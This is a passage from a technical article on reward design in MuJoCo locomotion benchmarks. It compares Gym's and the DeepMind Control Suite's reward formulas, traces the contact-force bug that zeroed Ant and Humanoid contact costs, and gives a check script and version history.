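The Farama Foundation gives three examples of real robots loaded into the version 5 tasks. For ANYmal, a four-legged robot, it sets Ant's control cost weight to 0.001, which is 1/500 of the default. For the Go1, a smaller four-legged robot, it uses 0.05 to penalise large actions more, though this is still a tenth of the default. For the OP3, a small humanoid, it sets the weight to 0 for prototyping.

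These numbers may not apply to other robots. The control cost grows with the number of motors and with the square of the action range, so a motor that accepts inputs up to 10 can add 100 times as much to it as one limited to 1. If the action is a target angle instead of a torque, the term measures how far the requested pose is from the one in which all the angles are zero, rather than effort.

Another option is to choose the weights later. The Farama Foundation's *mo halfcheetah* page describes a version of HalfCheetah that returns the forward reward and the control cost as two separate numbers. Weights of 1 and 0.1 recover the standard task, and a researcher can try others to see how much each reduction in effort lowers the speed.

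Tuning by hand takes much more work as the number of terms grows. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite one robot whose reward had as many as 16 terms with 11 different weights, and note that adjusting a single setting may take four more training runs. In their method, the user sets a torque limit instead of a weight, and a limit in physical units is easier to choose than a coefficient like 0.001.

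## Bounded rewards in the DeepMind Control Suite

DeepMind released the Control Suite in January 2018 as an alternative to Gym's continuous-control tasks. It runs on the same physics engine and has its own hopper, walker, cheetah, humanoid and swimmer. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1. Episodes last 1,000 steps and don't end after a fall, so every return lies between 0 and 1,000.

In *DeepMind Control Suite*, Tassa, Doron and colleagues (2018) wanted scores that researchers could interpret easily and average across tasks. Gym's scores differ too much in scale for that. A 10% improvement on a Humanoid return of 11,600 adds 1,160 points, about three times the return of a very good Swimmer agent. The suite's first release had no ant, but they planned to add a different four-legged robot.

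The suite doesn't end an episode when a robot falls, so only the reward can discourage falling. Its robots also start in varied poses, to stop a policy from succeeding by memorising one sequence of movements. A walker that starts on the ground has to get up before it can earn much reward, which Gym's Walker2d never has to do.

The suite's interface also makes it harder to mistake the time limit for a fall. Each step returns a reward and a discount. The discount is 0 if no further reward can follow and 1 if the episode could have continued. The locomotion tasks return a discount of 1 on every step, including the last.

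### The tolerance function

The suite's rewards use a function called `tolerance`, which converts a measurement x, such as a speed or a height, into a number between 0 and 1. Its other inputs are a lower and an upper bound, a margin m, a value v at the margin, and the shape of a curve. The result is 1 if x is within the bounds. If x is outside them, the result is 0 when m is 0. When m is positive, the result falls gradually along the curve as x moves away from the bounds, and equals v at a distance m from the nearest bound.

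ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.utils.rewards.common*, which adapts the function for another library of simulated robot tasks, includes formulas for the curves. Let d be the distance from x to the nearest bound, divided by m. Three of the shapes then simplify to

Gaussian: v^(d²)

linear: 1 − (1 − v) · d, or 0 if that is negative

quadratic: 1 − (1 − v) · d², or 0 if that is negative

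The default shape is Gaussian, with v = 0.1. The table shows each shape for a running task with a lower bound of 10 m/s, no upper bound and a margin of 10 m/s.

| Speed (m/s) | Linear, v = 0 | Gaussian, v = 0.1 | Quadratic, v = 0 | No margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0 |
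| 9 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The shape of the reward curve affects the speeds at which a robot gains most from going faster. Speeding up from 9 to 10 m/s adds 0.1 with the linear curve but only about 0.02 with the Gaussian. With no margin, a robot gets no reward until it reaches 10 m/s, so it can't learn from partial progress.

(Copies of the function can differ. ManiSkill's version of a fourth shape, the hyperbolic one, drops from 1 to 0.5 as soon as x leaves the bounds, and with v = 0.1 it gives 0.048 at the margin. None of the rewards below uses that shape.)

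### The walker

The suite's walker has a standing task, a walking task and a running task. *Stickman Domain*, code for a flat stick figure that builds on the suite and borrows from its walker, shows how to combine posture and speed:

posture = (3 · standing + upright) / 4

reward = posture · (5 · move + 1) / 6

The standing term is a Gaussian tolerance on the torso's height. According to a comment in the file, the walker's threshold is 1.2 m (the stick figure's is 1.15 m), and the margin is half the threshold. The upright term is (1 + cos θ)/2, where θ is the torso's tilt, so it is 1 when the torso is vertical, 0.5 when horizontal and 0 when upside down. The move term rises linearly from 0 at a standstill to 1 at the target speed, which is 1 m/s for walking and 8 m/s for running.

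The next table gives the return for keeping up one behaviour for a whole episode. It uses the 1.2 m threshold.

| Behaviour | Posture | Walking task | Running task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running upright at 8 m/s | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Walking upright at 1 m/s | 1 | 1,000 | 271 |
| Moving at 1 m/s on its knees, torso vertical at 0.6 m | 0.325 | 325 | 88 |
| Standing still | 1 | 167 | 167 |
| Sliding flat on the ground at 1 m/s | 0.125 | 125 | 34 |
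| Lying still | 0.125 | 21 | 21 |

The reward multiplies the posture and speed terms, so speed adds little without good posture. A walker that slides flat on the ground can't earn more than 125 points at any speed, which is less than it would earn by standing still. If the reward averaged the two terms instead, sliding at the target speed would earn 0.56 per step and standing still would earn 0.5.

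The formula is more lenient about crouching and leaning. On the walking task, the robot gets almost twice as much reward for moving on its knees as for standing still. Leaning forward by 45 degrees reduces the reward by less than 4% if the torso stays above 1.2 m, whereas Gym's Hopper ends the episode at about 11 degrees. The walking task also has no upper speed limit, so a policy that sprints gets the maximum reward.

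### Standing still and diving

Because of the "+ 1" in the speed factor, a walker that stands perfectly but doesn't move gets a sixth of the maximum, or 167 points, instead of nothing. In Gym's Humanoid, standing earns 5,000 points, 43% of the best return that Mania and colleagues reported and 80% of the return for walking at 1 m/s.

A smaller reward for standing makes it less risky to try walking. Suppose the suite's walker moves at 1 m/s until it falls and then lies still. On the walking task, it earns more than it would by standing for the whole episode if it stays up for at least 149 steps. At the same speed, Gym's Walker2d must stay up for more than 500 steps, and Gym's Humanoid for more than 800.

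The advantage over Walker2d nearly disappears when measured in simulated time. The stick-figure code uses 0.025-second control steps, so 149 steps last about 3.7 seconds, while 500 Walker2d steps last 4 seconds.

A walker moving at 1 m/s earns less in the running task, where the target speed is eight times higher. It must stay up for more than 583 steps, or 14.6 seconds, before falling to earn more than one that stands still. The suite's reward can therefore still favour standing still over a slow, unreliable gait.

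Diving scores badly on both tasks. If a walker took half a second to fall forward and earned the full reward throughout the fall, it would get 20 points in those 20 steps. Lying on the ground for the other 980 steps would add another 20. The total of about 40 is a quarter of what it gets for standing. In Gym, a dive loses reward because it ends the episode, but here the episode continues and the walker earns almost nothing while it lies on the ground.

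### The humanoid and its flat region

The humanoid's reward has separate factors for height, tilt, effort and speed. ManiSkill's *Source code for mani_skill.envs.tasks.control.humanoid*, an adaptation of the suite's code, includes a version that multiplies all four:

reward = small control · standing · upright · move

- The standing factor is a Gaussian tolerance on the height of the head, with a lower bound of 1.4 m and a margin of 0.35 m.
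- The upright factor is 1 up to a tilt of about 26 degrees, 0.53 when the torso is horizontal and 0 when it is upside down.
- The small-control factor is (4 + c)/5, where c is the average of 1 − a² over the motors.
- The move factor is the humanoid's speed divided by the target, up to 1. The targets are 1 m/s for walking and 10 m/s for running.

This version has no "+ 1" in the speed factor, so a humanoid that stands still gets no reward on the walking and running tasks. With the walker's speed factor, it would get up to 167.

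The effort penalty reduces the reward by a percentage, which is 20% for full-strength control and about 7% for uniformly random actions. A humanoid that can't yet stand earns almost no reward, so the penalty for forceful movements is tiny. An untrained ant in Gym, by contrast, loses more points to its control cost than it gains from its alive bonus.

Height is much more of a problem for a beginner. This table gives the standing factor at several head heights.

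| Head height (m) | Standing factor |
|---|---|
| 1.4 or more | 1 |
| 1.2 | 0.47 |
| 1.05 | 0.1 |
| 0.7 | 0.0001 |
| 0.2 | about 0.000000000002 |

A humanoid that learns to raise its head from 0.2 to 0.7 m has made progress towards standing, but it gains at most 0.1 points over a whole episode, which most learning algorithms can't distinguish from noise. The walker's reward reflects partial progress more strongly because its posture term averages height and tilt. Lifting its torso from horizontal to vertical doubles its reward even if the torso is still too low.

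Tassa and colleagues tested three algorithms on the suite in 2018. The table gives the algorithms' average returns after 100 million training steps. D4PG, an extension of DDPG, gathers experience from 32 copies of the task running at once.

| Task | A3C | DDPG | D4PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, stand | 378 | 970 | 993 |
| Walker, walk | 311 | 976 | 983 |
| Walker, run | 192 | 786 | 840 |
| Humanoid, stand | 6 | 643 | 947 |
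| Humanoid, walk | 2 | 654 | 931 |
| Humanoid, run | 1 | 168 | 464 |
| Hopper, hop | 0.5 | 501 | 560 |

A3C's humanoid scores are what we would expect if the robot never left the flat region. D4PG also failed when it had to learn from camera images, scoring 9, 3 and 1 on the same humanoid tasks. But the humanoid has 21 motors and the walker has 6, which could also explain why A3C did so much worse on the humanoid than on the walker. D4PG succeeded with ordinary observations, so an algorithm can get through the flat region, at least with that much experience.

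It can also be hard to tell how much of a score came from standing and how much from moving. DDPG scored 168 on the humanoid's running task, almost exactly what perfect standing would earn with the walker's speed factor. But it averaged only 643 on the standing task, so its humanoids probably weren't standing perfectly in the running task either, and some of the 168 points may have come from movement.

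### The cheetah has no posture term

The suite's cheetah has a much simpler reward:

r(v) = max(0, min(v/10, 1))

Here v is forward speed in m/s. *Cheetah Domain*, an extension of the suite's cheetah with extra tasks such as flips, computes the same quantity as a linear tolerance and measures the speed of the centre of mass. The reward doesn't depend on posture, so a cheetah that slides on its back at 2 m/s earns 200 points, a fifth of the maximum. The upside-down gait that Irpan described in Gym would also earn reward here.

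Because of the limits at 0 and 10 m/s, total reward also no longer tracks net distance. In Gym, backward movement cancels forward reward, but in the suite it earns 0. A cheetah that spent half its time moving forward at 5 m/s and half moving backward at 5 m/s would earn 250 points and end where it started. Running forward at a steady 5 m/s would earn 500, but rocking back and forth becomes another possible local optimum.

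The upper limit on the reward favours a steady pace. A cheetah that alternates between 5 and 15 m/s averages 10 m/s but earns only 750 points, while one that runs at a constant 10 m/s earns 1,000. Gym's forward reward would be the same for both. In the suite, speeds above 10 m/s earn no extra reward, so the cheetah can settle into a gait somewhat faster than that instead of speeding up further.

### Odd gaits in the suite

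The humanoid doesn't have to face the direction it is moving. Tassa and colleagues mention running backwards and sideways as possible solutions, and consider this variety useful for exploring local optima. In ManiSkill's four-factor version, the move factor uses speed in any horizontal direction, so a humanoid that runs in circles can earn as much as one that runs straight. None of the suite's factors measures rhythm, symmetry or the use of both legs.

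Before the release, the developers looked for exploits by running several learning algorithms on every task. They changed the designs until the physics was stable and at least one algorithm solved each benchmark task as intended, and they put tasks that no algorithm could solve in a separate set. This test is sensible, but it only catches exploits that the algorithms of 2018 could find. *dm_control* (Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues, 2020), a later description of the software, recommends an interactive viewer for inspecting a policy that seems to exploit the physics.

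### Later versions of the design

Some developers who adapted the humanoid reward changed it considerably. ManiSkill's standard walking task ends the episode if the torso drops below 0.7 m or rises above 2 m, and its reward is

(1 + small control · move · upright · standing) / 2

The 1 is an alive bonus. A humanoid that stands still now earns 500 of the 1,000 available points, so standing is again worth half as much as successful walking, as it is in Gym's Walker2d at 1 m/s.

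For running, ManiSkill drops the bounded reward altogether:

reward = 0.1 · (5 + 1.25 · v − 0.1 · ‖a‖²)

These are the weights of Gym's Humanoid, without the contact cost and divided by ten. According to a comment in the code, the formula comes from a running task in MJX, a version of MuJoCo for graphics processors. At the suite's target speed of 10 m/s, it gives up to 1.75 points per step, so the return can exceed 1,000. ManiSkill also contains "hard" versions without a fall rule, but the developers have disabled them, noting that they need more testing with SAC. The developers don't explain why they went back to Gym's formula, but the flat region is a plausible reason, because an alive bonus rewards a policy early in training for every extra step it stays upright.

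MotrixLab's *3D Humanoid Robot* instead adds more factors. Its reward is the product of posture, speed, energy and gait terms, and the gait term is itself a product of five factors covering the heading of the torso and head, the direction and tilt of the pelvis, and the height of the feet. The foot-height factor gives full reward only up to 0.3 m above the ground, which discourages high kicks, and the heading factors discourage running sideways.

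Because the factors are multiplied, each extra one makes the reward stricter. With eight factors, a humanoid that scores 0.9 on each earns 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, per step. If any factor is close to 0, improving the other seven has almost no effect on the reward. Adding factors can exclude more odd gaits, but it also makes it harder to learn an acceptable one in the first place.

HumanoidBench, released in 2024, extends this kind of benchmark to a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands and various whole-body tasks. Leading learning algorithms performed poorly on most of them. A hierarchical method did better when it could build on reliable basic skills such as walking and reaching. This result is consistent with posture and movement being difficult to learn together, though the tasks also require skills that none of the Gym robots need. MuJoCo Playground, released in 2025, includes versions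 of the suite's tasks that run on graphics processors, which lets an algorithm gather experience much faster.

### Choosing between bounded and unbounded rewards

Bounded rewards make it easier to recognize a bad policy. According to the 2020 description of the suite, researchers can be confident that any score below 800 is suboptimal. D4PG's score of 464 on the humanoid running task therefore leaves room for improvement. Researchers can't tell this from a Gym return without a comparison.

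The acrobot task is an exception to this rule because its double pendulum has to swing up before it can earn much reward. In 2018, Tassa and colleagues thought that scores near 600 were probably close to the best possible. A walker or humanoid that starts on the ground also loses some points while it gets up.

Different behaviours can earn the same bounded score, just as they can in Gym. On the walker's running task, a return of 500 could come from a steady upright run at 3.2 m/s or from running at 8 m/s with half the full posture reward. Reporting posture and average speed separately would distinguish the two.

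Gym's rewards are more useful for comparing algorithms that already perform well. On the Control Suite's Walker walking task, DDPG and D4PG scored 976 and 983 out of a possible 1,000, and D4PG scored 968 even from camera images, which leaves little room to rank better methods. Returns in Gym's HalfCheetah can keep rising as long as the robot gets faster.

With an unbounded reward, the designer also doesn't have to guess how fast a robot can go. The suite's cheetah reaches its maximum reward at 10 m/s, but the highest HalfCheetah returns on Wizwand imply much higher speeds.

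## Contact costs and the contact forces that were silently zero

Ant and Humanoid also lose reward when the ground pushes hard on the robot. Ant's contact cost is too small to matter much, but in Humanoid one violent impact can cancel the alive bonus for that step. Both tasks read the forces from an array in MuJoCo. From MuJoCo 2.0 onwards, that array contained only zeros unless a program told the simulator to fill it, which versions 2 and 3 of the tasks didn't do. On the newer simulator, robots in these versions therefore trained with no contact cost and with a large block of observations that were always zero.

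### What the array contains

The array, `cfrc_ext`, has one row for each body in the robot model. Each row contains six numbers, three for the external force on the body and three for the torque, or twisting force. Ant and Humanoid each have 13 body parts, and the array has another row for the "worldbody", the fixed frame in which the robot moves. That row is always zero. Versions 2 to 4 include it, which gives 14 × 6 = 84 numbers, while version 5 leaves it out and has 78.

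The reward formula squares and sums these contact forces to get the contact cost, and the policy also receives them as part of its observation. A fault in the array can therefore change both the reward and the observation.

### Ant's clipped cost

Ant limits each entry fᵢ of the array to between −1 and 1 before squaring it:

contact cost = 0.0005 · Σᵢ clip(fᵢ, −1, 1)²

With 78 contact-force entries, the contact cost can't exceed 0.039 per step, or 39 points over a full episode. The ant can make up for that by travelling another 1.95 metres during the episode's 50 seconds. The control cost of running all eight motors at full strength is about a hundred times as large.

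Clipping also removes most of the difference between a hard impact and a soft one. The ant weighs about 0.91 kg, so when it stands evenly on four feet, the ground pushes up on each foot with about 2.2 newtons, which is already above the limit of 1. A foot that hits the ground with 50 newtons therefore gets the same vertical force value as a foot at rest. The harder impact can still raise the contact cost slightly, because it may also push the sideways forces and torques to their limits, but no single body part can add more than 6 × 0.0005 = 0.003 per step.

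| What touches the ground | Cost per step | Cost over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the ant is in the air) | 0 | 0 |
| The torso only | 0.0005 to 0.003 | 0.5 to 3 |
| Four feet, sharing the weight evenly | 0.002 to 0.012 | 2 to 12 |
| Every entry at its limit | 0.039 | 39 |

The term acts more like a small penalty for touching the ground than a penalty for hitting it. An ant lying on its back with its legs in the air may even be penalized less than one that stands. But lifting a foot adds at most 0.003 points of reward per step, the same as moving 3 millimetres per second faster. That could determine which of two gaits of almost equal speed scores higher, but it is much too small to deter an ant from flailing, dragging a leg or staying on its back.

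### Humanoid's capped cost

Humanoid doesn't clip the individual entries. It multiplies the sum of their squares by a tiny weight and caps the result:

contact cost = min(0.0000005 · Σᵢ fᵢ², 10)

Doubling a force therefore quadruples its cost until the total reaches the cap. This table gives the cost of a force on a single body part, ignoring torques.

| Force (newtons) | Cost per step | Extra speed that earns the same (m/s) |
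|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.005 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3,162 | 5 | 4 |
| 4,472 or more | 10 | 8 |

Gentle contact is barely penalised, but a humanoid that lands with 1,000 newtons on one foot loses half a point of reward on that timestep. Splitting the same force evenly between two feet reduces the loss to a quarter of a point. The penalty could therefore discourage stamping and high jumps, and it slightly favours landings that spread the force across limbs or over a longer time.

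The contact cost is capped at 10, twice the alive bonus. Without the cap, a simulation error that produced a contact force of 100,000 newtons would subtract 5,000 points from the return, as much as the humanoid gains by standing for a whole episode. With it, all forces above about 4,500 newtons incur the same penalty.

The Farama Foundation's documentation is inconsistent about where the cap goes. An older page multiplies the squared forces by the weight and then clips the result, as in the formula above. The current page clips the squared forces first and then multiplies. Read literally, the current formula would limit the cost to 0.0000005 × 10 = 0.000005 per step, or 0.005 points per episode, which is too little to affect anything.

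The older order is almost certainly correct. The current page's list of arguments describes the range as a clamp on the contact cost term, which is the final value, and according to the page's version history, version 5 restored version 3's defaults. The check at the end of this section can settle this, since any contact cost above 0.000005 rules out the formula as printed.

### How the forces became zero

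MuJoCo computes contact forces while it solves the equations of motion. A separate function, `mj_rnePostConstraint`, then adds up the external forces on each body and writes the totals to `cfrc_ext`, an array that MuJoCo doesn't need to move the robot. Earlier versions ran this function by default. MuJoCo 2.0 stopped doing so, which saves time for programs that never read the array.

Gym's version 2 and 3 tasks kept reading the array without calling the function, so all 84 values were zero and the contact cost was too. The code ran without an error because the array still existed and had the right shape. The fault was also hard to spot in a video because the feet still struck the ground and the robot still moved correctly.

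Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Swimmer don't use contact forces in their rewards or observations, so the fault didn't affect them.

### The first reports and the version limit

In June 2019 the GitHub user pratikac reported in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the last 84 of Ant's 111 observations were always zero. Some of them should have been nonzero, since the ant was standing on the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid and pointed out that the rewards of both robots now depended on the installed version of MuJoCo.

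One of Gym's maintainers preferred to stay with the older simulator unless somebody had a compelling reason to upgrade. Another participant raised several objections, but Gym restricted its MuJoCo tasks to versions of mujoco-py below 2.0. Users could still run MuJoCo 2.0 with other software, or override the restriction. The maintainers considered the restriction a small loss because, as one of them put it, the tasks "don't really work with mujoco 2.0 anyway".

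One participant in the discussion argued that scores from papers that had already used the newer simulator couldn't be compared with scores from older versions, though methods tested on the same version could still be compared. They also suggested that the faulty tasks might be harder, because the policy received less information.

In a second report, *Observation in Humanoid/Ant-v2* on GitHub, a user noted that most of the observations were zeros. The maintainers closed it in favour of an older discussion. Two users objected, one arguing that the contact forces are part of the reward and shouldn't change with the combination of software. That user's workaround produced the same rewards as MuJoCo 1.50 when the states were equal, but the user warned that only the original versions could guarantee a match with a published paper.

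Many people used MuJoCo 2 with Gym despite the restriction and got incorrect results, according to the description of *Fix gym rewards by automatically evaluating cfrc_ext*, a proposed change to mujoco-py on GitHub. The change, which replaced an earlier proposal by the same programmer, would have made the wrapper fill the array automatically. This was a sensible place for a repair because it would have corrected the old tasks without any change to Gym.

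Users kept getting zeros all the same. The Farama Foundation still warns about the fault in version 3 and earlier, and recommends a mujoco-py version below 2.0 to anyone who wants to report results with contact forces. (The warning mentions problems with versions *above* 2.0, which leaves out 2.0 itself. The 2019 reports were about 2.0, so it belongs with the faulty versions.)

### The 2022 printout

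In February 2022, JamesKCS objected in *Contact forces are still zero in Ant-v2* that the issue had been closed without being fixed. The official advice was to go back to an older simulator, but the installation instructions told users to install MuJoCo 2.1.0. JamesKCS installed that version and ran Ant-v2 for 10 million steps with random actions, and all 84 contact entries stayed at zero.

Another programmer suggested a modified copy of Gym that used DeepMind's dm_control package instead of mujoco-py. JamesKCS ran it for 100,000 steps and printed the minimum and maximum of each observation. The contact entries were still all zero, and a shorter run of Ant-v3 gave a similar result. Changing the Python wrapper didn't help, as we would expect if the cause lay in what MuJoCo calculates by default.

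The other programmer then pointed out that a free licence was now available for the older simulator. JamesKCS installed MuJoCo 1.5 and ran the script for a million steps, and this time it printed nonzero contact forces.

Only nine of the 14 rows, those for the torso and the two movable parts of each leg, ever contained a force. The worldbody's row was zero, as it should be, and so were the rows for the four short pieces that join the legs to the torso. The 9 × 6 = 54 active entries would limit the contact cost to 0.027 per step, or 27 points per episode instead of 39. A trained ant might land in positions that random actions never produced, so 39 is still the safe upper bound.

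Every active entry had a maximum of 1. The minimum was −1 for the first five entries in each row and 0 for the sixth. We would expect the vertical force never to be negative, since the ground can push a robot up but can't pull it down. This suggests that each row lists the three torques before the three forces, whereas the Farama Foundation's page for Ant-v4 lists the forces first. The order doesn't affect the contact cost, but a researcher who took the third entry for the vertical force would be reading a torque.

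(The first observation is the height of the torso, and it ranged from 0.23 to 1.23 metres. In a million random steps, the ant therefore never sank below its lower limit of 0.2 metres, although it did jump past the upper limit of 1.0. This agrees with the earlier calculation that an ant can hardly end an episode by falling over.)

### Ant-v4 and the unfair comparison

Version 4 replaced mujoco-py with DeepMind's `mujoco` package, and the developers also fixed the contact forces. But in Ant they made both the 84 contact-force observations and the contact cost depend on a single argument, `use_contact_forces`, which is off by default. Ant-v4 therefore has 27 observations and no contact cost unless the user turns it on.

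This choice was based on a comparison made during the development of version 4. The Farama Foundation's older Gym page cites it as evidence that training with contact forces can perform worse than training without them.

The two setups in that comparison had different reward functions, because one included the contact forces in its observations and subtracted the contact cost from the reward, while the other did neither. The first could score lower because the extra observations made learning harder, or just because its formula subtracted more points. A user reported the problem to Gymnasium's developers in a discussion copied on Lightrun, a site for programmers, as *MuJoCo.Ant contact forces being off by default*. On December 15, 2022, the maintainer Rodrigo de Lazcano agreed that the original justification was wrong, apologised, and promised to run the suggested experiments that weekend.

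For a given policy, removing Ant's contact cost raises the return by at most 39 points, so subtracting the cost can't by itself explain a larger gap between the two sides. The cost might also have changed what the policies learned, but it is so small that the 84 extra inputs are a more likely cause of any large gap. Contact observations may still hurt learning, although this experiment couldn't establish that.

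De Lazcano didn't think the mistake required a new version. He noted that Ant-v4 has the same reward as versions 2 and 3 when contact forces are switched on, and that the old versions remained available for reproducing past research. A second maintainer agreed that a note in the documentation should be enough.

The older Gym documentation page includes the contact cost in Ant-v4's total reward, even though the default task leaves it out. It also lists 27 observations at the top and 111 further down.

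### Humanoid-v4 and its missing cost

In Humanoid-v4, the contact cost was always 0. The environment kept the 84 contact observations, and according to the older Farama Foundation page, the contact forces were no longer always zero. The current page describes the zero cost as a bug in one place, but elsewhere says that version 4 had removed the cost and its settings.

Users had no easy way to notice that the contact forces were zero. The older page includes the contact cost in Humanoid-v4's total reward and explains how to calculate it, so a researcher who read that page would reasonably have assumed that the humanoid was penalized for hard landings.

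Ant-v4 and Humanoid-v4 therefore had no contact cost by default. Leaving it out was a deliberate choice in Ant, based on a flawed experiment, and a mistake in Humanoid.

### What version 5 restored

Version 5 restored the contact cost in Ant and Humanoid. Ant now always includes it, and Humanoid uses the weight and cap from version 3. Setting `contact_cost_weight` to 0 turns the cost off. A separate argument, `include_cfrc_ext_in_observation`, controls whether the policy receives the contact forces and is on by default.

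The developers also removed the worldbody's six zeros from the observations, so each Ant-v5 observation has 105 values instead of 111. They fixed a reporting error in Ant too. The environment returns each reward term separately for logging, and the entry for the control cost had sometimes contained the contact cost.

The next table lists the default behaviour unless it says otherwise.

| Task and simulator | Contact observations | Contact cost |
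|---|---|---|
| Ant and Humanoid, versions 2 and 3, MuJoCo below 2.0 | 84, working | yes |
| Ant and Humanoid, versions 2 and 3, MuJoCo 2.0 or later | 84, all zero | always 0 |
| Ant-v4 | none | none |
| Ant-v4 with `use_contact_forces=True` | 84, working | yes |
| Humanoid-v4 | 84, working | always 0 |
| Ant-v5 and Humanoid-v5 | 78, working | yes |

The default Ant-v4 handles contact in almost the same way as a faulty Ant-v2. Neither has a contact cost, and both give the policy 27 useful observations, but Ant-v4 omits the contact forces that are always zero in the faulty Ant-v2.

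The documentation for EnvPool, a library that runs many copies of a task at once, lists 27 observation values for both Ant-v4 and Ant-v5. A policy trained on Gymnasium's Ant-v5 with the default settings takes 105 as input, so it can't run on EnvPool's Ant-v5 without changes.

### Missing penalties and missing observations

The fault in versions 2 and 3 removed both a penalty and some observations, and these two changes can affect a robot differently.

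The missing penalty raises the score of any given gait by exactly the contact cost that should have been subtracted. For Ant, that is at most 39 points, or 0.65% of the 6,000 points that EnvPool lists as the task's reward threshold. For Humanoid, the increase depends on the gait. If the forces on the robot averaged the equivalent of 1,000 newtons on one foot at every step, the fault would add 500 points per episode. A humanoid that lands softly would gain much less. The missing penalty also removes a reason to land softly, so a policy trained without it might develop a harder gait.

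The missing observations don't change a gait's score, but they could make a good gait harder to learn. For Ant, the loss is probably modest. Clipping makes the contact entries work roughly like touch sensors, since a foot that bears a quarter of the ant's weight already gives the maximum value for vertical force. On flat ground, the policy can get much of the same information from the torso's height and tilt and the joint angles, which together determine where each foot is.

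Inputs that are always zero do little harm by themselves. A neural network multiplies each input by weights, so a zero adds nothing to the output, and its weights receive no training signal from the reward. With 256 units in the first layer, the faulty Ant has 84 × 256 = 21,504 such weights. They use memory and computing time, but the network can represent the same policies as one with 27 inputs. The main danger is in programs that divide each observation by its standard deviation. A constant input has a standard deviation of zero, so these programs need a safeguard against dividing by zero.

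Working contact observations can also cause trouble, particularly in Humanoid. Its documentation doesn't mention clipping the forces that the policy receives, so a hard landing could produce a value of 1,000 alongside joint angles of around 1. A program that doesn't rescale its inputs may then overreact to the contact forces. For this reason, the developers' original conclusion about contact observations could turn out to be right.

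There is little numerical evidence on how these changes affect learning. In its announcement of version 5, the Farama Foundation reports 5–7% faster training with PPO from Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of learning algorithms. That gain came from removing observations that were always zero. With contact forces switched on, these made up 6 of Ant's 111 inputs (about 5%), and they made up 28 of Humanoid's 376 (about 7%). The figure therefore measures the effect of a smaller observation, not of restoring the contact cost or the forces.

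Version 5 has separate settings for the contact cost and the contact force observations, so a researcher can test their effects fairly. The same algorithm can be trained with both on, both off, and each on alone, and all the policies can then be scored with the same reward formula. Ant-v4 allowed only three of these four combinations. A user could switch on the contact forces and set the weight of the contact cost to 0, but couldn't apply the cost without also giving the policy the observations. A user can recreate the conditions of the old fault in version 5 by setting `contact_cost_weight=0` and `include_cfrc_ext_in_observation=False`.

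### A check for working contact forces

This script takes 10,000 random actions in version 5. It counts the contact entries that were ever nonzero and records the largest contact cost.

```python
import gymnasium as gym
import numpy as np

env = gym.make("Ant-v5")          # or "Humanoid-v5"
obs, info = env.reset(seed=0)
env.action_space.seed(0)
largest_force = np.zeros(78)
largest_cost = 0.0

for _ in range(10_000):
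    action = env.action_space.sample()
    obs, reward, terminated, truncated, info = env.step(action)
    largest_force = np.maximum(largest_force, np.abs(obs[-78:]))
    largest_cost = max(largest_cost, -info["reward_contact"])
    if terminated or truncated:
        obs, info = env.reset()

print(np.count_nonzero(largest_force), "of 78 entries active")
print("largest contact cost:", largest_cost)
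```

If the contact forces are working, both numbers should be above zero. For Ant, the pattern in JamesKCS's printout suggests about 54 active entries, and the largest cost should not exceed 0.039. For Humanoid, a cost above 0.000005 confirms that the cap applies after the weight.

The script won't work unchanged on older versions. The simplest check in versions 2 and 3 is to let the ant drop to the ground, take a few dozen more steps and print `env.unwrapped.sim.data.cfrc_ext`. If every number is zero while the ant is standing, the simulator isn't filling the array.

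## What changed from version 0 to version 5

A name such as Hopper-v5 identifies a task only if the developers raise the version number whenever they change the environment's behaviour. Towers and colleagues say this convention is meant to make research reproducible. It also suits the library's original purpose. *OpenAI Gym* (2016), which introduced the library, argues that researchers need good benchmarks for comparing algorithms.

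The developers have mostly given the locomotion tasks a new version number when they changed them. For example, they corrected the alive bonus and gave Walker2d's feet equal grip in version 5. But in October 2021 they altered the Humanoid robot without changing its version numbers, so Humanoid-v2 and Humanoid-v3 can each refer to two different robots.

### Dates, packages and simulators

| Version | First release | Date | Simulator package | Main change |
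|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gym 0.0.1 | 2016 | mujoco-py before 1.50 | first release |
| 1 | Gym 0.1.0 | soon after version 0 | mujoco-py before 1.50 | 1,000-step limit, reward thresholds |
| 2 | Gym 0.9.5 | January 26, 2018 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | new simulator |
| 3 | Gym 0.12.0 | February 26, 2019 | mujoco-py 1.50 or later | adjustable weights and bounds |
| 4 | Gym 0.24.0 | May 25, 2022 | mujoco, 2.2.0 at release | DeepMind's package, fewer options |
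| 5 | Gymnasium 1.0.0 | October 8, 2024 | mujoco 2.3.3 or later | corrections, support for other robots |

The Farama Foundation's announcement of version 5 dates version 3 to 2018, but Gym 0.12.0 came out in February 2019. The foundation's *Gym Release Notes* list Gym 0.9.5 in January 2018 and Gym 0.12.5 in May 2019, which is consistent with the later date. OpenAI recorded version 2's switch to the new simulator on January 24, 2018, two days before the release.

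The announcement lists mujoco 2.2.0 as the minimum for version 4, while the individual task pages list 2.1.3. According to the release notes, the new tasks used 2.2.0. mujoco 2.1.3 may be the oldest package that can run them, but 2.2.0 is the better choice for reproducing an early version 4 result.

The second test release of Gymnasium 1.0 already included version 5, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium*, a copy of the project's release notes. A version 5 score can therefore be slightly older than Gymnasium 1.0.0. The Farama Foundation published the first test release on February 13, 2024, and announced version 5 on October 4, four days before the final release.

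### From version 0 to version 4

Version 1 corrected several configuration errors and raised the time limit to 1,000 steps. A longer limit changes the return even if the robot moves as before. For example, a hopper that receives 3 points per step has a return of 1,500 after 500 steps and 3,000 after 1,000.

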